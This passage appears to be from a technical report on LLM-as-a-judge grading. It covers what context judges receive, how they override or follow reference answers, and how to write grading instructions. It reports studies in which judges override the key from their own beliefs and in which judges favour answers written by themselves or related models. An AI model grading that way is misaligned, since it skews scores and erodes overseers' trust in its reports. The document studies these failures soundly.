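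Context is less useful for deciding whether an answer is complete. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judges candidate answers to 200 ambiguous questions that each need several answers. Half of the candidate answers covered only half of the reference. When GPT-4.1 listed the candidate's claims and checked each against the reference, it recognised only 16% of these partial answers as incomplete, because the claims they made were correct. When it listed the reference's claims and looked for them in the candidate, it recognised 87% of them as incomplete.

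A judge that checks an answer against a summary works in the first of these directions, so it could easily accept an incomplete answer. It still needs the references, or a clear question, to know what a full answer contains. How much the judge should require is a separate choice. Zhang's hand labels for 60 answers set a looser standard than the main test, and under that standard, checking the candidate's claims did better than grading the whole answer.

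### Metrics that used the passage before judge models

Researchers were showing the source text to automatic graders before they used language models as judges. In 2019, Anthony Chen and colleagues tested metrics on NarrativeQA and other reading datasets, including a version of BERTScore whose word vectors also took in the passage and the question. They concluded that BERTScore followed human grades no better than word matching did. Bonomo and colleagues point out that the systems in that study read summaries, which are much easier than whole books, and could copy words from the text, which favours word matching.

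In 2020 the same group published MOCHA, a collection of about 40,000 human grades for answers from six datasets. They used it to train LERC, a metric that takes the passage, question, reference and candidate as input. LERC matched human grades much better than the older metrics, but its lead doesn't show how much the passage helped, because LERC had also been trained on human grades.

### How well judges use a text

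In error-checking tests by Kumar and colleagues, giving the judge the source text improved accuracy more than changing the judge did. The most expensive of the three judges cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.565 to 0.587 without the source text and from 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

Even with the source, the judges made many mistakes. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, built ContextualJudgeBench to measure how well judges handle such texts. It has 2,000 pairs of responses, each with the text that the responses should be based on, which can be up to nearly 10,000 tokens long. The judge has to pick the better response by applying four criteria in a fixed order:

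1. Does the response answer when the text contains the answer, and decline when it doesn't?
2. Does the text support everything in the response?
3. Does the response cover what matters?
4. Is it free of unnecessary material?

In one pair, both responses correctly name the Minnesota Timberwolves as the team with the first pick in the 2015 NBA draft. One also makes a claim about the Los Angeles Lakers that the text doesn't support, so it should lose. A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose correctly with the responses in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%. The best of 20 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%, and the best model trained specifically as a judge scored 51.4%.

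Those scores probably understate how well a current judge would grade short answers. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and half of the benchmark concerns completeness and conciseness, which matter less when answers are five words long. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) still describes judging against a text as difficult, but the evidence it cites is this same benchmark.

### Four kinds of context

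A developer who wants to add context can choose between a summary, selected passages, the whole document and web search results.

| Context | Coverage | Cost per grade | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Main events and characters | About 650 tokens for a NarrativeQA story | Rejecting a true detail that the summary omits |
| Retrieved passages | Fine detail, if the search finds the right place | A search and usually a few thousand tokens at most | Relying on a passage that is about something else |
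| Whole document | Everything in the source | About 74,000 tokens for an average LiteraryQA book | Overlooking or misreading the relevant lines |
| Web search results | General facts, including recent ones | From one search and one model call to several of each | Searching for the wrong thing, or trusting an outdated page |

The best context depends on where the questions came from. A summary suits NarrativeQA, but NovelQA, another test on novels, uses books that average 179,000 tokens. Its questions are about details that its makers linked to particular paragraphs. A plot summary would omit many of those details, so the linked paragraphs would be much more useful.

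### When the summary is silent

A summary can support an answer, contradict it or not address it. Only a contradiction is good evidence that the answer is wrong. If a judge treats an omission as a contradiction, it will penalise systems for using details from the book that the summary leaves out.

Some standard tools make this mistake when given incomplete texts. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) used deliberately incomplete contexts to test the faithfulness score from RAGAS, a widely used evaluation package. The score measures whether a response stays within its context. RAGAS gave less than full marks to all 20 responses, including five that a human grader considered free of unsupported claims, and no cut-off score separated the good responses from the bad. A judge set up for the task agreed with the human on 19 of the 20. The sample is tiny and had only one human grader, but a faithfulness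 score is a poor substitute for a correctness grade when the judge has only a summary.

A detail's absence from the summary isn't evidence that the answer is right either. A system could invent a conversation too minor for any summary to mention, and a judge with only the summary couldn't catch it. If such details decide many grades, the judge needs passages from the book or the whole text.

### Passages or the whole book

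Most of a long source has nothing to do with any one answer. Kumar and colleagues kept only the 11% of the source most relevant to the claims being checked, and the judge still found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. Their sources were far shorter than novels. The relevant share of a novel is probably much smaller, but it is also harder to find.

Adding irrelevant documents did less harm than supplying the wrong one. Placing the true source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors that the judge found by 2 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the true source with a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised the number of unfounded complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. When a search is unreliable, it therefore seems better to show the judge several passages than only one.

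Giving the judge the whole book removes the need for a separate search, but the judge must then find the relevant lines itself. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) tested this by giving models entire novels and asking whether statements about them were true. Each true statement had a false counterpart, and a model got credit only if it judged both correctly.

| Model | Books up to 75,000 tokens | Books of 75,000 to 127,000 tokens |
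|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 55.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.8% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 43.2% | 39.7% |

The researchers caution that the drops are small and could reflect differences between the books or statements. The low scores on the shorter books are more informative, since they show that having the full text did not guarantee a correct verdict. Today's models are much stronger, so these figures are a reason to test a whole-book judge rather than rule one out.

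Cost used to be a major obstacle to giving the judge a whole book. *FABLES* (2024) compared four ways of checking claims in book summaries: with no text, with passages from a keyword search, with passages chosen by people, and with the entire book. The last option was so expensive that the study tried it on only seven books, all under 125,000 tokens. Recent work doesn't settle which option is best. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found judging still very difficult, but it tested long answers, not long sources, and left judges that retrieve evidence to future work.

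### Web search results

General knowledge questions may have no source document, so the judge has to look for evidence. In *SAGE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025) built a judge that doesn't see the reference answers. It searches the web, summarises what it finds, considers whether that is enough to decide, and then searches again with a better query.

The researchers compared its verdicts with the majority vote of three human graders, who did have the references. The table gives Cohen's κ for answers by GPT-4o mini, which was also the judge in the first four rows. In the last row, GPT-4 compared the answers with the references.

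| Judge | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One search, raw results | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One search, results summarised and assessed | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three searches, summarised and assessed | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| References instead of search | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Judges without search mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. For example, when one system was asked who sings the theme song of the television show *Half & Half*, it named Erica Campbell, and these judges accepted the answer. A search led to pages that named Melonie Daniels.

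A single search brought more than half of the total gain on HotpotQA and about half on AmbigQA. Grading an answer took 1.7 seconds without search, 3.2 seconds with one search and 26 seconds with the full procedure, which needs ten model calls. The full procedure also cost much more than a single search, but still less than half a cent per answer.

References worked better than search on HotpotQA for all three systems tested, and search worked better on AmbigQA. The AmbigQA result is surprising because the human graders worked from the references. It also depended on the search engine. When Badshah and colleagues replaced the original engine, κ fell from 0.91 to 0.85 with Brave and to 0.70 with Tavily, which is no better than using references.

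They also examined 100 cases in which the full procedure disagreed with the human graders. In 32%, the largest group, the judge had accurate evidence but reasoned incorrectly. In 23% it misunderstood the question, and in 15% it found too little evidence. In another 13% the evidence was unclear and the judge relied on what it had learned in training (see the next section). Better search would help with only some of these cases.

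### Searching only when the judge is unsure

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested a judge that searches only if it isn't confident and gives no verdict if it remains unsure. They first measured how always searching affects a judge's accuracy. Four small judges, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, graded two systems' answers to 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, with and without the top three search results. The table shows the range across the four judges.

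| Dataset | Qwen3-8B's answers: no search | With search | Llama 3.1 70B's answers: no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 68–78% | 79–86% | 72–78% | 78–82% |
| NQ-Open | 52–63% | 71–79% | 62–64% | 69–72% |
| PopQA | 44–68% | 84–88% | 60–66% | 75–77% |
| HotpotQA | 54–68% | 69–78% | 63–67% | 68–72% |

Giving judges search results improved their accuracy in all 32 comparisons. In each of the eight combinations of dataset and system, the weakest judge with search results was at least as accurate as the best judge without them. The average gain was 18 points for Qwen's answers and 8 for Llama's, perhaps because a stronger system's mistakes are harder to spot.

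These accuracies measure agreement with labels from another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared each answer with the references. If a search led a judge to accept a correct answer that the references lacked, that would probably count as a mistake, so the true accuracy with search could be higher.

Search also corrected some confident errors. One judge accepted Chad as the North African country with a plain green flag, then changed its verdict when a search result mentioned Libya. But Libya gave up that flag in 2011, so the reference answer was out of date, and the judge treated a web description of the old flag as current.

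To decide when to search, Badshah and colleagues use the probability p that the judge model assigns to the verdict "True". Its uncertainty is

U = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when the model is certain. If U is below a first threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the judge sees the search results and grades again, and the new verdict stands if its uncertainty is below a second threshold. If not, the answer goes to a person.

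The researchers used answers with known labels to choose the pair of thresholds that allowed the most verdicts while keeping an upper confidence limit on the error rate below a target. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers with a target of 20%, search raised the share of NQ-Open answers that received a verdict from 7% to 82%. With a target of 5%, no answers received a verdict, even with search. An error rate of 20% is too high for most purposes, so a developer would need a much better judge.

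Retrieval made the judge less certain on 14% to 29% of the answers, depending on the dataset. Giving the judge nine results instead of three hardly changed coverage on three datasets and lowered it from 48% to 36% on PopQA, although the paper describes coverage as stable.

Some of the benefit came from the prompt rather than the evidence. In one control, the researchers used the search prompt but included no search results. On HotpotQA, with the 20% target, coverage was 5% with the ordinary prompt, 57% with the search prompt alone and 74% with the full method. The paper's discussion gives 7% or less for the controls without search, which doesn't match the 57% in its results. Perhaps telling a judge to look for support makes it less likely to accept an answer without any. A fair test of whether context helps should therefore include the same prompt without context.

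The promised limit on errors is less certain when researchers try many pairs of thresholds and keep the best, because the chosen pair is more likely to have looked good only by chance. A strict correction for this cut coverage on NQ-Open from 82% to 5%. Badshah and colleagues argue that the correction is far too cautious, and the uncorrected thresholds did keep average errors within the target in their tests. The uncorrected thresholds also held up on TriviaQA and HotpotQA when the researchers repeated the searches three months later and found many different pages.

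A grader for questions about books could use the same arrangement, starting with the summary and retrieving passages only when the summary isn't enough for a confident verdict. Most prompts would stay short, and the judge could still check details that the summary omits. The thresholds from web search wouldn't carry over, so the developer would have to set new ones using graded answers about books.

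## When the judge overrides the reference

A judge overrides the references when it accepts an answer that would fail when compared with them, or rejects one that would pass. The override is *evidence-based* if a text in the judge's prompt supports the verdict, and *belief-based* if the verdict rests only on what the judge model learned in training.

A judge can reach the same verdict from evidence or from belief. With the summary, it can accept the answer that Indefer Jones's nephew was his only male relative because a sentence in the summary supports it. Without the summary, it might accept the answer based on what it learned about the novel in training. A reader can check the first verdict against that sentence but would have to go back to the novel to check the second.

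### The Jamestown example

*Towards Robust QA Evaluation via Open LLMs* (Kamalloo, Upadhyay and Lin, 2024) presents as a success a case where the judge overrode the reference based on its own belief. The question was who lived in Jamestown before the English arrived. The reference answer was "Uninhabited", and the candidate answer was "Virginia Algonquians". The judge wrote three explanations, each ending in a verdict, and the majority verdict decided the grade. In all three, the judge wrote that Algonquians had lived in the area. It accepted the candidate answer for that reason in two of them, and rejected it in the other because it contradicted the reference.

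The judge therefore held the same belief each time but resolved the conflict differently. The prompt didn't specify how to resolve it. It told the judge to use its "internal knowledge" as well as the references, and to accept an answer that either supported.

The argument for letting the judge override the reference is that references are sometimes wrong, and a strict judge then marks down correct answers. Outdated references are a common cause. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier for time-sensitive questions on AmbigQA, and it flagged about 30% of the questions. Removing these questions raised the accuracy of every system by a few points. The classifier also flagged some questions whose answers can't change, such as who played James Bond in *Licence to Kill*, so the true share is probably lower. A judge with access to the current answer could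 accept it even if nobody had corrected the dataset.

But the overall results in the Jamestown paper give this argument little support. Kamalloo and colleagues found that their judges corrected most of the errors exact match makes because of wording, level of detail or incomplete reference lists. The judges had only a limited effect on errors caused by faulty data, such as the Jamestown one.

The reference may be correct. The English are usually said to have chosen the island partly because nobody lived on it, although Algonquian peoples lived all around it. "Uninhabited" would then be true of the island but not of the wider area, and the judge's explanations covered only the wider area.

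### What a fixed key is worth

If the judge follows the references, a score is the share of answers that agree with a published key, and another team can check it with a different judge. Letting the judge override references based on what it learned in training makes the score depend on the judge model as well. Replacing the judge with a newer version then changes the grading standard, even if the dataset stays the same.

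Errors in the key are also easier to find. Anyone can read the key, notice "Uninhabited" and correct it for all later users. A judge's false belief isn't written in any file, so someone has to recheck individual verdicts to find it. Badshah and colleagues warn that such mistakes can pass undetected into later decisions.

Whether a judge makes the grades more accurate by overriding references it believes are wrong depends on which is right more often, the judge or the reference. Suppose that 3% of a dataset's references are wrong, that the judge model would itself get 10% of the questions wrong, and that the errors are unrelated. In 1,000 questions, there will be about 27 where only the judge is right and 97 where only the reference is. A judge that always preferred its own answer would do much more harm than good. A judge that overrode the reference only when it was nearly certain would do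 better, but models are sometimes certain and wrong. On a harder test, the judge would get more than 10% of the questions wrong, so overriding would be even riskier.

An override can spoil a measurement even when the accepted answer is reasonable. Baan and colleagues gave their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, one reference per question to test whether a system had found the meaning the user intended. They checked 30 verdicts by hand and found one mistake, which was a belief-based override. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the user was asking who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The system answered as if the user had asked for the characters' names, and the judge accepted this.

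Baan and colleagues find the answer hard to fault because it stated which question it was answering, and they call it correct because the boy and girl are unnamed. But the girl in Dr. Seuss's book is called Sally. If the answer stated that neither child has a name, the judge accepted a factual error, and the people checking the judge's work missed it.

### A test with false references

*Judging Against the Reference*, from January 2026, measured how often judges disregard a reference that conflicts with the answer they would give. The questions came from four datasets, with about 1,000 each from NQ-Open, PopQA (facts about people, places and works) and SciQ (school science), and 452 from FreshQA, whose answers change at different speeds.

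For each question, the researchers replaced the true reference with a false one. In a *random swap*, the false reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For a question about the best goalkeeper of the 2006 football World Cup, "Gianluigi Buffon" became "Joyce John II", who was not a footballer. In a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that a person might give, such as "Jens Lehmann", another goalkeeper. The researchers kept only swaps that conflicted with the judges' own knowledge.

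GPT-4o then wrote two candidate answers to each question, one stating the true answer and the other the false one. Pairing each candidate with each of the two references gives four pairings per question. A judge that follows the reference should accept the candidate in the two pairings where it matches the reference and reject it in the other two. Thirteen judges graded the pairings using the SimpleQA prompt.

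The table shows how often five of the judges gave the verdict that the reference required, for random swaps on NQ-Open.

| Reference | Candidate | Required verdict | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 30B, thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Correct | 94.5% | 99.4% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| True | False | Incorrect | 98.5% | 95.7% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.1% |
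| False | False | Correct | 26.8% | 54.3% | 50.6% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| False | True | Incorrect | 91.7% | 74.1% | 88.7% | 83.6% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy gap, in points | | | 37.3 | 33.4 | 28.9 | 7.2 | 2.8 |

The last row is the paper's main measure,

gap = ACCᵒ − ACCˢ

where ACCᵒ is the judge's average accuracy over the two pairings with the original reference, and ACCˢ its average over the two with the swapped one. For GPT-4o, ACCᵒ is (94.5 + 98.5) / 2 = 96.5 and ACCˢ is (26.8 + 91.7) / 2 = 59.25, so the gap is 37.3. (For the thinking version of Qwen3, which reasons at length before it answers, the pairings imply a gap of 7.9 instead of the 7.2 that the paper reports.)

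The gap combines two failures. GPT-4o accepted only 26.8% of the answers that matched a false reference, but it also accepted only 8.3% of the true answers that contradicted one. With a false reference, it usually rejected both candidates, as if an answer had to match both the reference and its own belief. Its beliefs therefore mostly made it stricter, and only rarely led it to accept a correct answer despite a false reference, as it did in the Jamestown example.

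The two best judges in the table erred in the opposite direction. GPT-5 rejected only 1.3% of the answers that matched a false reference, but accepted 7.4% of the true answers that contradicted one. For the thinking version of Qwen3, the figures were 1.8% and 16.4%. Accepting these true answers breaks the rule, but it would make the scores more accurate on a dataset with wrong references.

GPT-5's largest accuracy gap across four datasets and two kinds of swap was 2.8 points, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that all the judges lose a substantial amount of accuracy. The paper is right that size didn't help, since Qwen2.5 had a gap of 23.7 points with 7 billion parameters and 30.4 with 32 billion. But the thinking versions of Qwen3 had much smaller gaps than the ordinary ones, at 14.6 points compared with 23.7 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 7.2 compared with 28.9 for the larger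 one.

### Why judges disregard a reference

The researchers tested whether conflict with the judge's belief caused the gap. They picked questions that a judge had answered differently from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the false reference. The gap almost disappeared. The judges could follow a false reference when they believed it, so the failures weren't simply due to poor instruction-following.

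The same result is also reassuring because it suggests that judges follow the reference when they don't know much about the subject. On these questions, the original reference contradicted the judge's own answer. A judge that held on to its answer would have graded badly with the original reference and well with the replacement, producing a gap in the other direction, but the gap was close to zero. Some of the conflicts were also mild. For a word meaning the separation of church and state, the reference was "separationism" and GPT-4o had answered "secularism".

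All the judges also had larger gaps when the false reference was a famous person rather than an obscure one. For false references that were people, the researchers used either one of the 50 people in PopQA with the most viewed Wikipedia pages or one of the 50 with the least viewed. A model has enough information about Elizabeth II to rule her out as a World Cup goalkeeper, but it may have none about an obscure person.

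Stable facts also produced larger gaps than changing ones. The gap on FreshQA was small for questions whose answers change quickly, and most judges had their largest gaps on SciQ, where the answers hardly change. This weakens the case for using belief-based override to correct outdated references, because judges are most likely to override the reference on settled facts, where it is least likely to be out of date.

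### What prompting can do

The researchers tried four other prompts on GPT-4o. The table shows its gap, in points, on two of the datasets.

| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA prompt | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Told to ignore outside knowledge | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Shown examples with swapped references | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
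| Told to reason step by step | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Step by step, majority of several runs | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 |

A direct instruction to grade only by the reference helped in every case, but it still left a gap of 22.5 points with random swaps on NQ-Open. The examples helped little and sometimes made the results worse.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for plausible swaps but widened it for random ones on three of the four datasets. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and the judge openly overrode the reference in all of them. Writing out its reasons gave the judge a chance to recall the true answer. In one case, the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* had been changed from "Shere Khan" to "Bing Russell". The judge noted that the reference was incorrect and failed the candidate for repeating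 it.

This seems to conflict with the good results of the thinking models. Those models were trained to reason, whereas GPT-4o was only told to, and the training may have made them better at keeping to their task. The study doesn't test this explanation, but it shows that developers can't assume a judge will follow instructions more closely when asked for its reasons.

### Are the false references too strange?

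Nobody would store "Joyce John II" as the answer to a question about goalkeepers, so it may be reasonable for a judge to override it. The researchers reply that a reference-based judge should apply any reference it is given. That is a fair reading of the SimpleQA prompt, but many developers would want a judge to reject an absurd reference. NarrativeQA contains references that are nearly as odd, such as the undergraduates in the question about Zuleika's journey.

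Plausible swaps are closer to the errors that most datasets contain, and they affected the judges much less. On NQ-Open, the gap fell from 37.3 to 13.0 for GPT-4o, from 33.4 to 3.5 for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 28.9 to 5.8 for the ordinary Qwen3 30B. GPT-5's gap was 1.2. Llama and Qwen3 accepted at least 96% of the answers that matched a plausible false reference, so most of their remaining errors came from accepting the true answer.

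GPT-4o still rejected 29% of the answers that matched a plausible false reference. If 10% of a dataset's references conflicted as strongly with what it had learned, a system that always gave the reference answer would lose about 3 points. That is a serious loss if the references are right and the judge's knowledge is out of date. The random swaps show that a judge can fail at a trivial comparison, but the plausible swaps better indicate how far off real scores might be.

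### Newer judges can also trust a reference too much

GPT-4o is now old, and GPT-5 also has a successor. The closest tests of other judges used different tasks, and in several of those tests the judge followed a bad reference too readily.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, tested judges that check the values an AI agent passes to a program, such as the ID of a car to rent. A note in the prompt gave the expected value and its source. When the researchers changed only that value to a wrong one, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points on two datasets, and acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58. None of the four judges was a frontier model, and the largest open one had 27 billion parameters.

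These results are consistent with those for GPT-4o. A model learns in training who Mowgli's enemy is, but not the ID of a rental car, so it has no basis for rejecting the note about the car. On a third dataset, where the wrong values were easier to recognise, acceptance of them rose much less. A question about a little-known novel is probably more like the rental car case than the *Jungle Book* one.

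Individual models also differ. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) gave judges of agents' actions a reference from a different task. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had agreement scores within 0.2 points of its scores with no reference, so it apparently ignored the wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were within 1.8 points of its scores with the right reference. *AgentJudgeBench* interprets this as anchoring on a reference regardless of its content. This is strange, because applying the wrong reference should have lowered the scores. Perhaps the presence of a reference affected Gemini more than the reference's content did.

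### When the summary is wrong or incomplete

When a judge overrides the reference based on evidence, its decision is only as reliable as that evidence. Eight books in NarrativeQA's test set had the summary of another book. A judge given one of these summaries could reject correct answers and cite the wrong summary in support. Summaries more often omit details, and these omissions can mislead the latest models.

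In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had four recent judges check answers that cited technical standards for the internet. The judges had to catch answers citing a standard that a newer one had replaced. They saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, which were usually enough to work out that one had replaced the other. In some conditions they also saw a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half of the record's entries, so it wrongly implied that 24 replaced standards were still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

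| Judge | Documents only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than without it, and raised no objection in most of the cases it missed. "No replacement recorded" was true, but the judges treated it much like a statement that no replacement existed. A judge could make the same mistake with a summary that leaves out a minor character.

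Labelling the record as unverified, or warning that it was incomplete, restored most of the lost catches for three of the four judges but also brought back false alarms. With the plain record, GPT-5.5 never wrongly flagged a standard that a newer one had only updated. It wrongly flagged 10 of 48 with the label and 8 with the warning, about as many as with no record. The judges therefore seem to have gone back to ignoring the record instead of weighing it against the documents. With a complete record, the judges caught at least 47 of 48 errors. The test covers one narrow task, and Shah and colleagues caution that a different choice of deleted entries can change a judge's losses considerably.

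Leaving out the right answer does more damage when the text the judge sees mentions a wrong one. In one experiment by Ma and colleagues, judges nearly always scored the correct value above the wrong ones when both were visible in the agent's records. When the correct value was hidden and a wrong one remained visible, they gave the correct value the higher score in only 40% to 49% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing. Similarly, if a summary names one of two servants in a house and the question is about the other, a judge could easily prefer the answer that names the servant it has read about.

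Judges may also fail to use good evidence when they are given a reference as well. In the test by Kumar and colleagues, the judge that relied mainly on the reference summary also had the source article, but its balanced accuracy was about 0.62, down from 0.77 with the article alone. Permission to override the reference would have helped that judge little.

### Mistakes that judge and candidate share

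Letting the judge override the reference based on its own beliefs does the most harm when the judge and the model that wrote the candidate answer make the same mistake. The judge then sets aside the reference that would have exposed the mistake and accepts the answer.

Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong on the first leaderboard, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. A strong judge from another developer can therefore still share the mistakes of the model it grades.

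Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others, the purest form of belief-based grading. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. To see why, suppose hypothetically that the judge would get 80 of 100 questions right and repeats 60% of the mistakes it has a chance to share.

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
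|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 90 |
| Correct answers that the judge also knows | 55 | 76 |
| Questions that both get wrong | 15 | 6 |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 9 | 4 |
| Score from the judge | 64 | 80 |

The weaker system gains more credit from mistakes it shares with the judge than it loses on correct answers that the judge marks wrong. The stronger system loses credit for 14 correct answers and gains it for only four shared mistakes, so a true difference of 30 points shrinks to 16. A judge that usually follows the references will distort scores much less, but each time it overrides one in favor of its own answer, it adds a little of this distortion. Shared mistakes may also be rarer in free text, which allows many more wrong answers than a multiple-choice test.

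Asking several judges doesn't remove shared mistakes. If k judges are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. They were all right on 290 of 1,000 items and all wrong on 51, although independent errors would have produced less than one item on which all nine were wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5, and that varying the model family or the style of the prompt didn't eliminate the shared errors. A unanimous panel is therefore weaker grounds for overriding a reference than it appears to be.

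### Leniency that favours some systems

A judge may also favour a system whose outputs resemble its own, even if the two don't make the same factual errors. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with requirements that a program can verify, such as whether a response follows a formatting instruction. When a response failed a requirement, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the bias moved systems' scores by up to 10 points. Combining several judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

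*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar bias when judges ranked medical answers. Judges from the same family as the model that wrote an answer placed it 1.27 positions higher on average than other judges did. That average includes judges grading their own answers, so part of the effect may be a preference for their own answers rather than for those of related models. Seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers when the researchers removed the grading criteria, so the criteria weren't the main cause.

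Not every study finds the bias. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the judge 5.6 Luna gave its own answers an average score of 0.874 and Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. Sonnet 5 gave Luna's answers 0.861 and its own 0.864. Both judges rated Sonnet's answers slightly higher, Luna by the larger margin, so neither clearly favoured itself. Both graded against a detailed rubric, which probably left less room for bias than letting them rely on their own knowledge would have.

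## Writing the grading instructions

Before writing the instructions, a developer has to decide whether the score should measure agreement with the stored references or correctness given the document. The two differ whenever an answer is correct but missing from the references, so the instructions have to specify how the judge should grade such answers.

### Choosing what the score measures

The choice also affects which judge looks best. Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand and disagreed with the test's own labels on nine. One of the nine gave the correct ratification date for the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution but left out the amendment's passage, which the reference also covered. Under the test's labels, the answer was incomplete, but Zhang accepted it.

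Changing nine labels reversed which of two prompts scored higher with GPT-4.1. The prompt that looked for each of the reference's claims in the candidate answer got 56 of the 60 right by the test's labels and 51 by Zhang's. The prompt that checked each of the candidate's claims against the reference got 49 right by the test's labels and 54 by Zhang's. Each prompt's verdicts were the same in both comparisons, so a developer who picks a prompt before deciding what the grading is for could easily pick the wrong one.

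The table suggests a purpose and a rule for common kinds of question.

| Questions | What the score should measure | What the judge sees | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | Agreement with the key | References | References always decide |
| Questions with a counterfactual or dated key | Agreement with the key | References, with the premise or date in the question | References always decide |
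| Questions about stories, especially "why" questions | Correctness given the document | References and summary | References decide unless the summary supports the candidate |
| Questions with many faulty references | Correctness given the document | References, and passages or the whole document | The document decides |
| Questions that need long answers | Correctness and coverage | The document and a list of points to cover | The document decides what is wrong, and the list what is missing |

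A counterfactual key contains answers that are false in the real world. *Judging Against the Reference* points out that some datasets include such answers to test whether a system follows an edited text. If the text makes Lyon the capital of France, the system should answer "Lyon", and a judge that relied on its own knowledge would mark that correct answer wrong. A dated key contains answers that were true on a particular day. Putting the date in the question removes most of the conflict between the key and the judge's more recent knowledge.

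Many evaluators still grade answers to questions about stories using only reference answers. *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about long narratives, uses a judge to check five times whether an answer agrees with the reference, allowing for differences in wording and detail. Repeating the check can make an uncertain verdict more stable, but it can't reveal a second cause of an event if the reference leaves it out.

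Long answers have to be graded differently. The answers in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* average more than 9,000 tokens, and the judge has to assess their organisation and consistency as well as their facts. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests for models that read long texts, separates errors from omissions when it grades summaries of legal cases. Each case has a short and a long reference summary. The judge takes the key points from the short one and checks the candidate's sentences against the long one, so it marks fewer true sentences as unsupported.

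### Three rules of precedence

If references always decide, the core instruction could be:

> Mark the candidate answer correct if it means the same as any one of the reference answers. Otherwise, mark it wrong. Follow the references even if they differ from what you know. You may use general knowledge to recognise another name, unit or wording for the same answer, but not to decide whether a reference is true. If you think a reference is mistaken, still grade by it and add the flag "doubtful reference".

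The sentence about general knowledge is there because a total ban on outside knowledge is too strict. The judge prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) has such a ban, and a judge that took it literally couldn't recognise "EPA" as the Environmental Protection Agency. *Judging Against the Reference* forbids only the use of outside knowledge to override the reference.

Prompt wording can make a large difference, although no prompt in that study stopped GPT-4o from overriding references. With plausible false references on NQ-Open, the accuracy gap was 22.9 points for an older prompt from Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues and 13.0 points for the SimpleQA prompt. The flag suggested in the draft above is untested. It lets the judge report a suspected error without changing the grade, and it gives the developer a list of references to check.

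The instruction must also specify whether an answer needs every item in a list or only one. Goloburda and colleagues wrote separate prompts for questions with several correct answers and questions with one. For the first type, the judge accepts any selection from the list but rejects the whole answer if it includes an item not on the list. For the second, it rejects a reply that hedges between a right and a wrong answer. A human annotator agreed with 99.3% of the grades they checked for the first type and 98.0% for the second.

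If references decide unless the summary supports the candidate, the instruction becomes:

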